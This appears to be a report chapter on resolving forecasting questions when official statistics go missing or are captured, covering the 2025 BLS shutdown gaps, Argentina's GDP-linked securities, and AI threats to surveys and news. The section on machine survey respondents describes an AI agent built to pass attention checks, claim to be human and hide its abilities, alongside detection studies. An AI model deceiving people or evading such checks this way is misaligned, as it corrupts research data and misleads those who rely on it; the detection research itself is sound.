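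The employer survey fared better because companies keep payroll records. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of BLS, said on social media that BLS could still collect October payrolls from firms but couldn't conduct the household survey retrospectively (Fortune, 2025). BLS cancelled the October jobs report and moved the October payroll figures into the November report, due on 16 December, according to Bloomberg's *BLS Cancels October Jobs Report After Missed Data in Shutdown* (2025).

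BLS collected no consumer prices during the shutdown either. It could obtain only some of the October data afterwards, so it also cancelled that month's consumer price index, according to Bloomberg's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025). It promised to publish October values "where possible" alongside the November ones.

The gap also affected later figures. BLS's *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on Consumer Expenditure Surveys* traces it into the rent indexes for April 2026 and the price indexes for 2027. BLS needs data on what households buy to weight the items in the 2027 indexes, but the Census Bureau collected none in October and November 2025. BLS consulted two expert panels in May 2026 and chose to adjust the weights of the survey responses it did have, which would keep its publications on schedule. One panel had unanimously advised against large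 extra costs for small gains in accuracy. The other asked how uncertain the results would be under each approach. When the 2027 indexes come out on time, a resolver will see no gap in them, even though the spending data behind them will be missing two months.

The jobs report for October 2026 has a more obvious defect. BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) came out on schedule on 6 November and put unemployment at 4.1%, but IndustryWeek noted that year-on-year comparisons from the household survey were unavailable because October 2025 fell in the shutdown. The report therefore can't settle a question that asks whether unemployment in October 2026 will be at least half a point higher than a year earlier. Anyone who checked only the 2026 survey would have missed the problem, because the gap is in the 2025 data.

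### How the markets were settled

Polymarket had contracts on October 2025 inflation when BLS cancelled that month's report. The full rules, as copied in Orrery's *Will monthly inflation increase by 0.5% or more in October?*, said that the market would resolve on the release of the BLS report for that month. They did not say what would happen if the report never appeared.

Polymarket nevertheless seems to have produced a winner. Orrery, another site that tracks the platform, lists the outcome "0.5% or more" as resolved No. Orrery's *Will monthly inflation increase by 0.3% in October?* shows 0.3% at 100 cents, which means traders treated it as certain. Struct's records show the last trades on 0.2% at 99.9 cents for No. In a separate contract on annual inflation, Struct shows 3.0% at 99.9 cents for Yes. Prices don't prove how a contract was resolved, but only one outcome in each set could win,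 and these prices leave little doubt about which ones did.

The winning numbers were the ones BLS had reported for September. The resolvers probably carried those figures forward, although the October rules didn't tell them to. On the evening of 13 November, the day the October report had been due, Polymarket opened its next monthly contract, *November Inflation*, with a rule for missing data, which the October contract had lacked. If BLS doesn't publish on schedule, the market may stay open until the next report is due and then settle on the latest month with data. The rule soon mattered because a one-month change for November can't be calculated without an October index. Traders gave 0.3% a 99% chance.

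Such a rule, written in advance for the case where the source fails, is a *fallback clause*. Polymarket's unemployment contracts already had one. The September 2025 contract and the November one, which Accrue reproduces, would use the last available month's rate if no data appeared by the next scheduled release. For October 2025, this clause would have given the September rate. A payroll contract copied by Orrery also had a note addressing the possibility that BLS would publish one combined figure for October and November.

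Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on events, originally settled its contracts as No if no data came out by the final deadline, according to its *CFTC Regulation 40.6 Amendment Regarding Contracts whose Source Agencies may be affected* (2023). That filing to its regulator extended the deadline after a shutdown until the data came out or six months had passed since the government reopened. Several members objected, pointing out that the terms of some contracts expressly said that missing data meant No and that Kalshi hadn't made such adjustments for late data before. Their complaint was reasonable, since people who had bought No shares could have been relying on those terms. Kalshi replied that its rulebook let it change a contract when the contract's data source became unreliable.

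For October 2025 the six months ended on 12 May 2026, and waiting longer would not have produced the household data. Kalshi's later *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024) covers that case. If missing data make the outcome impossible to determine, the exchange divides the money between the two sides in a "fair payout allocation". Both filings predate the gap in the data, so they describe Kalshi's options but not which one it used.

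The choice of rule could decide the result even if nobody disputed the facts about prices. One Kalshi contract, which Barchart reported on, was a bet on whether consumer prices would rise by more than 0.2% in October 2025. The answer would have been No under Kalshi's rule before 2023, but Yes if Kalshi had carried forward the September figure, as Polymarket apparently did. Under the 2024 rule, both sides might have received part of the money.

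Much older contracts had the same weakness. Bloomberg's *Traders in $7 Trillion Market Turn to Obscure Option to CPI Data* (2025) described investors in inflation-linked securities going back to decades-old fallback clauses that nobody had tested.

### Four ways to treat a gap

*Annulment* was the most honest option for October inflation, since the number needed to settle the contracts did not exist. It also distorts the record less than it did in the survey model, because a budget dispute in Congress cancels questions about high and low inflation alike. But a sponsor looking at an annulled question has to know which kind of data gap caused the annulment.

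Waiting for late data works when the underlying records survive. A question about October payrolls could be settled a few weeks late, but one about October unemployment could never be settled. Before choosing a deadline, a question writer can find out whether the source relies on existing records or on surveys about the present. Many questions about structural harm depend on surveys, and nobody can run a survey in 2033 to measure what adults knew in 2032.

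*Substitution* allows the question to be resolved but can change its meaning. Carrying forward the latest figure is simple and usually close for a stable series over one month. It is a poor choice for slow harm because it assumes that nothing has changed since the last good reading. If the invented survey collapsed after its 2026 edition, the recorded fall under this clause would be zero and the question would resolve No.

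Another series may be a better substitute. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago estimates the unemployment rate in real time, and MNI's *Chicago Fed Sees Marginal U/E Rate Rise In Oct* reported the bank's final estimate for October 2025 as 4.36%. The last official rate then available was 4.32%, for August. Rounded to one decimal place, these are 4.4% and 4.3%, so a question with a threshold of 4.4% would have resolved Yes using the Chicago Fed estimate and No using the August rate. The two figures differ by 0.04 percentage points, well within the official survey's margin of error.

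The Chicago estimate was not fully independent either. According to MNI's *Chicago Fed Suggests Small Unemployment Uptick In October*, the lack of the September jobs report made the model's October estimate more uncertain than usual. This is a mild *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables or weakens several sources at once. A substitute that uses the official series as an input may track it well for years but become less reliable when the official figures are missing and the substitute is needed.

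*Counting the gap as an outcome* means resolving a question as Yes if the report is missing. This looks attractive for questions about institutional decline, because a statistical office may stop publishing if AI damages it badly enough. The rule also gives a clear answer when the usual evidence has disappeared.

If every gap in official statistics counted as Yes, a question about whether AI had disabled official labour statistics would have resolved Yes in November 2025 because Congress hadn't passed a budget and the government had shut down. Adding to the survey model a 10% chance that a shutdown cancels the survey, regardless of the state of public knowledge, lowers the probability of severe harm after a gap from 71% to 42%. It raises the probability of no harm from 12% to 33%, so a third of the Yes rulings in the model would be false.

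A writer could exclude gaps caused by a lapse in funding. That would have worked for October 2025, but somebody must still decide why a report is missing, and the next report may be late for a reason the exclusion doesn't cover. The delay might also have several causes, such as a shutdown at an office that had already lost the staff it needed to recover.

Asking about the gap separately is safer. Accrue's *BLS delays another CPI release before 2027?* shows a contract that resolves Yes if BLS misses a scheduled date for the price index or announces a delay. The contract measures whether BLS publishes on time, regardless of the reason for any delay. Such questions still need careful wording. Mantic's *CPI data released for October 2025?* shows a question from the forecasting site Manifold that would resolve Yes if BLS "officially released" the October data by the end of January 2026. Because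 BLS had promised to publish some October values but not others, a resolver could have argued for either answer.

### Neglect or manipulation

On one view, the present danger to these statistics is neglect. They are deteriorating because agencies lack money, staff and willing respondents, which can happen without anyone falsifying them. The best support for this view is that the decline is too old and widespread to be explained by any single government's wish to flatter its record. Household response was already falling in 2015, and Johnson points to falling response rates in employment surveys in several European countries before the pandemic. He also notes that US statistical agencies have coped with shrinking budgets and reluctant respondents for decades.

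McEntarfer also blamed the shutdown for the missing jobs report, writing "No conspiracy here, folks," according to Fortune. She had little reason to protect the administration, since President Trump had fired her after a weak jobs report that summer. BLS then published the payroll figures it could recover and omitted the unrecoverable household figures, which is consistent with her explanation.

All 14 experts GAO interviewed agreed that the jobs report rests on accepted statistical practice, and 12 considered its accuracy acceptable for economic policy and business decisions. The other two neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO chose the experts for their range of views, so they don't represent data users in general. Approval of an agency's methods is also weaker evidence about how the agency will behave under pressure.

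Neglect and interference can reinforce each other. Johnson describes recent staff reductions and budget cuts as unprecedented and lists political interference among the threats to the agencies. In 2025 the Departments of Commerce and Labor eliminated three advisory committees that had given BLS outside advice, and a year later GAO was still waiting for a plan to replace that advice. An agency with fewer experts inside and outside would be slower to notice a distorted figure, whether a bad sample or a minister had distorted it. A forecaster who accepts that neglect explains what happened in October 2025 may still be unsure whether it will explain the next missing or doubtful number.

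## Captured statistical agencies and tampered sources

A doubtful number can be harder to deal with than a missing one. When BLS cancelled its October 2025 reports, everyone could see the gap, and exchanges had to find a rule to cover it. *Capture* is control of a source by someone who gains from what it reports. A captured source can keep publishing on schedule, so a fallback clause for missing data never applies, and waiting a month only produces another figure from the same office. A resolver who wants to reject the number has to accuse the publisher of wrongdoing, usually without proof.

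Capture also produces errors aimed at a particular threshold, whereas the errors from a shrinking sample are unrelated to any threshold. A finance ministry that owes money when growth passes 3.22% knows the threshold, and may need to lower the reported figure only slightly to stay under it.

Argentina is the best-documented case of a government with this kind of power over its own debts. AI played no part in it.

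### Securities that paid when the economy grew

Manipulation of Argentina's inflation index began in early 2007, after the government removed the official who ran the index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. The manipulation hurt holders of inflation-linked bonds. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) came to regard Argentina's reporting of both inflation and GDP as inaccurate and formally censured the country in February 2013.

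Argentina had also issued securities linked to GDP, in debt restructurings in 2005 and 2010. They offered creditors a share of the gains if the economy did better than the government's growth forecasts, which some creditors thought were too gloomy. The contract set a benchmark level of GDP for every year to 2034. Argentina owed a payment for any year in which real GDP was above the benchmark and had grown faster than the benchmark, as long as total payments stayed under a cap. It paid about $10 billion in all, and nothing for 2009 or 2012, when growth was weak.

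INDEC published Argentina's GDP figures and came under the Ministry of Economy. The ministry then calculated what Argentina owed, and its calculations bound investors except in cases of bad faith, wilful misconduct or manifest error. The debtor therefore had authority over the data source and also acted as resolver.

### The change of base year

Real GDP values each year's output at the prices of a fixed base year, so that inflation doesn't count as growth. International guidance is to replace the base year every five to ten years, because it goes out of date. Argentina kept 1993 as its base year until March 2014, when INDEC published its first figures with a 2004 base.

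When statisticians adopt a new base year, they update prices, what they count and how much weight each industry gets, so the old and new series can show different growth for the same year. Argentina's growth in 2008, for example, was 6.76% in the old series and 3.10% in the new one. For 2013, the new series showed growth of 2.93%, below the 3.22% growth in the contract's benchmark. In December 2014, Argentina announced that it would pay nothing for 2013.

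The contract had a rule for this situation. If INDEC changed the base year, the benchmark had to change too:

adjusted benchmark = original benchmark × (GDP in new prices / GDP in 1993 prices).

The two sides disagreed about which year's GDP belonged in the fraction. Argentina calculated it from 2012 GDP, the last year with full official figures in both series, and applied that fraction to every later year. This left the benchmark's growth rates unchanged. The investors recalculated the fraction each year from that year's GDP.

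| | Argentina's reading | Investors' reading |
|---|---|---|
| GDP used in the fraction | 2012, for all later years | Each year's own |
| Growth needed in 2013 | 3.22% | 1.26% |
| Growth reported for 2013 | 2.93% | 2.93% |
| Payment due | No | Yes |

Under the investors' reading, whether Argentina owed a payment would depend entirely on GDP in 1993 prices until the securities expired in 2035, however obsolete that measure became. Call the original benchmark B, GDP in 1993 prices O and GDP in new prices N. The first condition for payment is that N must exceed B × N/O. This simplifies to O > B, so the new series cancels out. It also cancels out of the growth condition.

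### What the London courts decided

English law governed the euro securities, and four investors sued in London. In *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, the High Court judge, Picken (2023), accepted their reading. The rule adjusted the benchmark for "each" year using GDP for "such" year, and Argentina's reading worked only if the judge added words about a different year. Argentina objected that nobody would tie a 30-year security to an outdated measure. Picken thought investors might well prefer a measure they knew to an unknown future one.

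Picken also considered the incentives. If a single year fixed the fraction, Argentina could look at draft figures for 2013 and then determine which year counted by choosing to publish the old series, the new one or both. Argentina replied that governments want to report strong growth because it impresses voters and lenders. Picken accepted that governments may have reasons not to understate growth, but he thought the deterrent was weaker than it looked, since voters experience the economy directly and an accurate figure could cost the state a lot of money.

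The investors' reading required GDP for the whole of 2013 in 1993 prices, but INDEC had published only the first three quarters. Argentina said it had since destroyed the data needed to complete the official estimate. The investors' expert estimated the fourth quarter from INDEC's own monthly index of economic activity, which in earlier years had closely matched the final GDP figures. This gave growth of 4.91%, well above 3.22%, and Picken accepted it.

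This repair depended on the quarterly and monthly data INDEC had published. A source that issues only one figure a year would have left the court with much less to work from.

Picken awarded about €1.330 billion for all holders of the euro securities, including €643 million for the four investors, plus interest from December 2014. He also ordered Argentina to apply the rule in later years, which means it must keep calculating GDP in 1993 prices. The experts agreed that no statistical office had ever kept up an old series this way, but that it was possible.

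The investors also argued that Argentina had produced its March 2014 figures in bad faith. Picken declined to decide this because he no longer needed to, and he thought it undesirable to rule unnecessarily on such a serious allegation against a sovereign state. The award therefore contains no finding that anyone manipulated GDP data.

The judge also did not find that the old series was more accurate. The experts agreed that a newer base year is likely to give a better estimate of output. The court enforced the measure that the contract required, although it was probably the poorer one. A resolver asked for the "true" growth rate would have had reason to choose the newer series and rule No.

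Argentina appealed and, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds EUR 1.3 billion judgment* (2024), had to pay €330 million into court as a condition of being heard. Popplewell (2024), in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*, gave the Court of Appeal's reasons for upholding the award in June 2024. Argentina accepted that the contract implied a duty to publish whatever data the contract needed to work, and Popplewell held that this included the old series. He noted that economists had proposed similar arrangements in 2004, before the securities existed, including freezing the GDP estimate at a set date and making governments maintain the old series until the contracts ended.

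Guillermo Nielsen, the former Argentine finance secretary who had led the 2005 restructuring, also weakened Argentina's case. He wrote publicly in 2014 that the securities should pay, because the adjusted benchmark had grown by only about 1.38%. Popplewell found it hard to call a reading absurd when Nielsen shared it. The UK Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2024, almost ten years after the payment date.

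Popplewell also observed that "true" GDP does not exist as a real-world concept. Any published figure depends on choices about what to count and how to value it, and the government largely makes those choices. Capture is therefore especially awkward for questions about GDP, because a resolver who distrusts the official figure can't look up the right one, and some changes to the figure are legitimate even when they save the government money.

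### Why similar claims failed in New York

Argentina had also issued dollar securities under New York law, with the same payment terms. Aurelius Capital Management and other hedge funds sued in New York over the same missed payment and lost before a district judge in March 2024. They lost again on appeal in *Argentine GDP-Linked Securities Litigation* (2025), where the Second Circuit decided that the funds had no right to bring the case and so did not rule on the base year or the adjustment rule.

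The obstacle was a *no-action clause*, which makes investors act through a trustee. Under section 4.8 of the trust agreement, an investor can sue only after notifying the trustee that the debtor has defaulted. Holders of at least 25% of the securities must also have asked the trustee to sue and offered to cover its costs, and 60 days must then have passed without the trustee acting or receiving contrary instructions from holders. Section 4.9 exempts investors suing for "principal and interest". The New York funds had not followed the section 4.8 procedure, so they needed this exemption.

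The securities pay an amount that depends on GDP and may be zero, rather than principal or interest in the ordinary sense. But paragraph 11 of the securities describes section 4.9 as covering the right to enforce "the payment of any amounts due hereunder".

Picken had to interpret the same wording because the trustee in London argued that the four investors couldn't claim in their own names. He reasoned that section 4.9 would be useless for these securities if it covered only principal and interest, so it had to include the GDP payments. The Second Circuit saw "some force" in that reading of paragraph 11 but rejected it because, in its view, a cross-reference to section 4.9 could not create a right that section 4.9 did not contain. The exception might still become useful, for instance if the parties amended the securities to add interest on a late payment.

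Unlike the New York funds, two of the four London claimants had gone through the trustee procedure. The trustee was also a party to the London case, so the court could order payment for all holders. Even on the Second Circuit's narrow reading of section 4.9, those two claimants would have had a way to sue.

Readers could easily mistake the New York result for a ruling on the figures. Argentina's law firm described a September 2025 ruling more carefully than it had described the 2024 one.

 

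Sullivan & Cromwell represented Argentina. Its *S&C Obtains Dismissal of Claims for Argentina in Litigation Over GDP-Linked Securities* (2025) states that some claims survived that September. By contrast, its account of the 2024 decision says the judge ruled that Argentina "does not owe" the funds more than $650 million, though it also explains that the ruling rested on the no-action clause. The Second Circuit expressly left open whether Argentina had broken the terms of the securities.

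The New York litigation continues. In September 2025 the district judge, Loretta Preska, allowed the trustee to pursue contract claims for later years but dismissed the claims for 2014 to 2016 as too late. Bloomberg Law's *Argentina Fails to Stop Suit Over GDP-Linked Securities Payments* (2025) valued the case at $5 billion or more, based on the plaintiffs' allegations. Preska also dismissed the trustee's bad-faith claims because the complaint didn't set out a valid legal case, without deciding from the evidence whether Argentina had acted in good faith. In January 2026 the hedge funds sued again, saying they now had the support of the required 25% of holders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Revive Dispute Over Argentina GDP-Linked Securities* (2026).

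Court rulings would have been a poor basis for settling a forecasting question about manipulation in this case. "Will a court find by the end of 2025 that Argentina reported its 2013 GDP in bad faith?" would have had to resolve No on the London and New York rulings, even though neither set of judges had tested the allegation.

### What the evidence shows about motive

Some facts look bad for Argentina. In August and September 2013 the ministry set aside money in its draft budget for a 2013 payment, based on projections in 1993 prices. INDEC then stopped the old series one quarter short of a full year, although Popplewell noted that the fourth-quarter figures were available. The new growth rate missed the benchmark by just 0.29 percentage points.

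Other facts support an innocent explanation. The IMF had been demanding a 2004 base year since June 2011, and in December 2013 it called for revised GDP data by the end of March 2014, which is when INDEC published them. Statistical agencies normally drop an old series after changing the base year. In 2016, after a change of government, INDEC revised growth for 2013 down to 2.3%. If officials had lowered the original figure to avoid paying, a more independent revision might have raised it.

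The figures also fit poorly with the simplest theory of capture, that the government manipulated every one of them to save money. Understating inflation reduced what Argentina owed on inflation-linked bonds. But the IMF's main complaint about the old GDP series was that it was too high, and overstated growth would tend to increase payments on the GDP securities. The evidence of interference with the price index is strong. The government had a clear financial interest in the 2013 GDP figure, but its intent remains unproven.

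### How outsiders detect capture

To check a suspect official statistic, outsiders need data on the same thing from a source the government doesn't control. In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), Alberto Cavallo collected prices from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011, built a price index for each country and compared it with official inflation.

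In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the online index came close to the official one in both level and main movements. In Argentina, online inflation was nearly three times the official rate. Relying on one supermarket, whose prices leave out rent and most services, is unlikely to explain this gap, because it should have produced similar gaps in the other four countries.

GDP is harder to check because nobody can collect it from a website. Luis Martínez checked reported GDP against satellite images of lights at night, which tend to brighten as an economy grows. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and uses Freedom in the World ratings to measure how authoritarian each one was. Martínez tested whether the same increase in light came with a larger increase in reported GDP under authoritarian governments.

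One researcher estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, true growth of 3% would be reported as roughly 4%, which would reverse the answer to a forecasting question with a threshold of 3.5%.

Light might track output differently in autocracies for reasons other than manipulation, such as a different mix of industries. Martínez checked many such differences, including economic structure and level of development, and they did not explain the result. The gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate and where institutions did less to restrain them, as we would expect if governments were manipulating the figures. But 35% is an average, so it can't show that a particular country falsified its figure in a particular year, and dividing every autocracy's growth rate by 1.35 would distort the figures of those that reported honestly.

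Both methods work because shopping and electric light can be observed without relying on the statistical office. There is no obvious outside record for checking the hypothetical survey of public knowledge. Search records or exam results might help, but AI could change those too. An investigator would also need comparison countries where the survey was known to be sound.

### When the accusation is wrong

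An accusation of capture is weak evidence by itself, because governments and their opponents can also gain from discrediting accurate figures. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of statistical agencies are captured, and that 80% of captured agencies and 10% of honest ones face accusations. Only about 30% of the accused agencies would then be captured, so a resolver who threw out every disputed figure would mostly throw out good ones.

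Greece prosecuted a statistician whose figures European officials had accepted. Andreas Georgiou became head of the country's statistical office in 2010, after a European Commission report found Greece's budget statistics open to political pressure. That November his office put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, up from an earlier estimate of 13.6%. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted the new figure without reservations. Critics in Greece accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify austerity, and prosecutors pursued him for years before the courts closed that case in 2019.

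A Greek court did convict Georgiou in 2017 on a different charge, breach of duty, because he had not put the figures to a vote of his office's board before sending them to Eurostat. He received a suspended two-year sentence. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Georgiou v. Greece* that his trial had been unfair, because Greece's highest criminal court had ignored his request to refer a question to the EU's Court of Justice. Both the conviction and the 2023 ruling concerned procedure. A forecasting rule that treated an agency as captured once a court had convicted its head would have rejected the Greek deficit figures for a reason unrelated to their accuracy.

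The United States had a milder case in August 2025, when President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). That day's jobs report had cut the estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs, and Trump claimed, without producing evidence, that the figures had been rigged against him. The cuts were ordinary revisions. During the 2024 presidential campaign, BLS under McEntarfer had also announced a preliminary downward revision of 818,000 jobs, which was awkward for the Democratic administration that had appointed her.

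The charge of past manipulation was therefore unsupported, but the dismissal created a new reason to worry about future manipulation. Anyone who runs BLS now knows that an unwelcome report can get them fired. One can only infer whether Trump meant to send that message, but the incentive to avoid such reports exists either way.

Trump's first choice to replace her, the conservative economist E. J. Antoni, did not get the post. The Senate instead confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist, in August 2026. His background is mildly reassuring, since a career statistician is more likely to recognise improper pressure and has a professional reputation to lose. But the president can still dismiss him. A forecaster worried about BLS would learn more by checking whether its figures still agree with unemployment insurance records and private payroll data.

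### An edit to a war map

People outside government can also tamper with a source. In November 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the 15th. The rules relied on an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group that tracks the front line. Around the deadline, the map showed a Russian advance over the location that determined the outcome. The contract settled as Yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map.

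The institute said that someone had made an unauthorised edit on the night of 15–16 November and that it had removed the edit before the next day's work began. The contract paid out on the basis of that edit. The timing strongly suggests a connection with the bet, but the institute did not give a motive in its statement.

In Argentina the financial interest came from the government's own debts. Here the contract may have supplied the motive, because it offered money to anyone who could change one location on one map for a few hours. Careful mapping by the rest of the institute's staff did not help once the market had settled. Requiring the advance to still appear on the map two days later would have defeated this edit, but it would not have helped with INDEC, where the same ministry remained in charge for years.

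## Surveys, records and indices produced by AI

AI systems can now fill in online surveys and publish articles in bulk, without the access to one organisation's files that altering the Myrnohrad map required. They also sort and estimate the figures in some published indices. AI causes some of the failures in surveys, news and indices, though it did not cause those at BLS and INDEC. Researchers disagree about how common these AI-caused failures are.

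### Machines that pass as survey respondents

Online survey companies pay people to answer questions, and they use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option, to weed out careless people and simple bots. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent to test whether such checks still work. One part of the program read each page of the survey. The other part, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini model, chose replies based on an invented person's age, income, education and other traits, along with all the answers so far. The program then waited about as long as that person would need to read the question, moved the mouse and typed with occasional mistakes.

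The AI respondent passed 99.8% of the attention checks, with 10 errors in 6,000 trials. When told to type 17 if it was human and the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time. It declined 97.7% of tasks that would have exposed unusual abilities, such as writing FORTRAN code or reciting the Constitution.

Westwood then analysed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging about 1,600 respondents each. Adding between 10 and 52 false respondents, all favouring one candidate, would have changed who was ahead. Adding 55 to 97 would have pushed the new lead outside the margin of error. The numbers are small because the race was close. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other side would reverse it. Reversing a ten-point lead would take more than 160.

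*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a managed panel, where an agent has to build a credible history over many surveys without triggering checks on its device and behaviour. It adds that nobody can reproduce the result because Westwood withheld the code. One of the reply's authors works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's study rejected the reply. The first objection is still a good one, and Westwood partly concedes it, noting that an attacker would need accounts that the panel then selects, and that polls which draw people by address or random phone number are probably immune.

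### Measurements on real panels

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents on seven platforms. They first gave 211 people an in-person survey with 12 detection tests, to learn how often real people fail them. Some tests were useless because many people failed them. Five worked well. At least one of these five was failed by 2.4% of the people and by every commercial AI agent given only simple instructions.

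We can roughly estimate the share of AI respondents by applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to the platforms' failure rates, if we assume that the tests catch every AI agent and that people fail them as often online as in person.

| Platform | Failed at least one test | Implied AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 10% |
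| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% | 18% |
| Mechanical Turk, via CloudResearch | 41.0% | 40% |

Both assumptions are doubtful. People at home can paste text or look things up, which makes the implied shares too high, while an agent that evades all five tests makes them too low. Prolific's rate is also not significantly different from the rate among people tested in person.

A study funded by Prolific found much lower figures. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The tool had correctly sorted all 125 chatbot surveys and all 124 human ones in a trial. But the study recruited only people with high approval ratings, Prolific has a commercial interest in the result, and Westwood points out that outsiders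 can't check the tool because the company hasn't released it. Both studies found that Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, is far worse than the rest.

People who paste in a chatbot's answer are a separate problem. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes and pasting in surveys of 250 people in July and August 2025. They suspected AI help with written answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm which answers AI had written. They saw no autonomous agents. Estimates depend heavily on the measure used. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that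 when the same team later blocked pasting, only 4.7% tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% followed an instruction in white text that people couldn't see.

The better countermeasures look more at how someone answers than at how good the answer is. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, checking typing patterns alone flagged every agent given simple instructions and no people. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that software that judges only the text does little better than guessing against an agent that plays a full persona. Combining several traces of behaviour raised the score by 0.14, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Making AI harder to use is less reliable. Data quality fell when Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk.

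One expert, who knew exactly which tests Zhang and colleagues used, built an agent that the tests never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. That would deter someone who does surveys for the money, but not someone with a large bet on the result, who might need only a few dozen responses. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep varying their tests so that nobody can prepare for them. This makes it harder to write a forecasting question, because the writer wants the survey to use the same published method in 2026 and 2032.

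### Machine respondents in the survey of public knowledge

In the invented survey of public knowledge, the true share of correct answers falls from 60% to 48%, and the question resolves Yes if the survey reports 50% or less. Suppose the people who respond are now perfectly representative, but some responses in 2032 come from AI agents that answer 95% of the questions correctly. If the agents' share is m, the survey reports

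48% × (1 − m) + 95% × m.

This passes 50% once m, the share of machine answers, exceeds about 4.3%. In a survey with 1,000 responses, about 43 machine answers would change a correct Yes into a false No. All but one of the platforms in the table had an implied AI share above 4.3% before screening.

If agents made up the same share, m, of responses in both years, they would raise both figures and shrink the fall from 12 points to 12 × (1 − m). Their share would have to exceed one sixth to bring the fall below ten points. The greatest risk is therefore that their share grows between the two surveys, as we would expect if people came to depend more on AI. If the survey's staff started screening out agents only in 2032, they would lower the later figure and exaggerate the decline.

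An agent playing a person would get some answers wrong. Westwood's program named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly overall, 30% when playing someone who hadn't finished high school and 95.5% when playing someone with a postgraduate degree. Its score depended on the mix of characters its operator chose and on how much knowledge the model gave each one. If neither changed, its answers would stay the same for years while real people forgot things. A resolver would see a steady figure with plausible differences between educational groups and no sign of error.

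Cruder bots would instead lower the figure. Andrew Gordon, who led the Prolific study, thinks most of the responses it flagged came from old-fashioned scripts, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots outperformed people on nearly every measure. A script that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time. If such scripts made up 29% of responses in 2032 and none in 2026, the survey would show a ten-point drop even if people knew as much as before.

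Screening out AI answers is harder in this survey than in most. One of Zhang and colleagues' five tests uses tasks that are easy for AI and very hard for people, and it wrongly flagged as AI a few of the people they tested in person. In a survey of what people know, rejecting answers for being too good could remove the best-informed adults and make knowledge appear to decline when it hasn't.

### One claim on many pages

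When a Polymarket contract depends on a consensus of credible reporting, the resolver reads news pages and decides whether they agree. Agreement is useful evidence when the reporters worked separately, but counting the pages that agree doesn't reveal whether they did. If three outlets each get a fact wrong one time in ten, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if two of them rewrote the third's article.

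Newspapers that reprint agency stories usually name the agency, so a reader can tell that ten articles have one origin. AI rewriting can remove that credit. In October 2026 Global News' *AI ‘journalists’ start to appear in Canada* described We News, a site whose invented reporters, labelled as AI-generated, cover more than 100 Canadian cities. A detection company examined just over 200 articles under one byline and concluded that AI had rewritten them from the CBC, CTV, the Montreal Gazette and others. Futurism's *Operator of Slop Farm That Plagiarizes Local Journalism* found that a similar site, National Today, published more than 300 articles in a day and added errors to the reporting it took.

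The network of John Mark Dougan, a source of Russian disinformation, shows how false claims can gain apparent confirmation in this way. Its 167 websites published AI-generated content under names such as the Boston Times. In 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots about 19 false stories from the network. According to an Axios article reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 152 of 570 answers repeated the falsehood outright and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. The other 389 contained no misinformation. The chatbots that repeated the stories had treated the sites as real newspapers. Someone who read a story on two of the sites and then heard it from a chatbot would have counted three confirmations of one invention. Chatbots have changed a lot since 2024, so the proportion is weak evidence about current systems.

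A resolver can reasonably reply that the Boston Times isn't credible reporting. Most disputes concern events that established newsrooms cover, and a careful person would look there first. Keeping a list of bad sites is a weaker defence. The Media Online (2026) reported that NewsGuard had counted 3,749 AI content farms in 16 languages, while the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach had found about 15,000 in French alone. The two may define such sites differently, but NewsGuard's list would miss thousands of the sites Manach found.

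Established outlets can be fooled as well. In October 2026 OpenAI exposed an Iran-based operation that used ChatGPT to fit articles to each publication's submission rules and to write emails to editors. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* reports that nearly 100 articles, under seven invented bylines, appeared in about a dozen outlets. A Florida newspaper received one through a syndication service it had worked with for years, and the publisher ran it without checking who had written it. A rule that accepted only known newspapers would have accepted that article.

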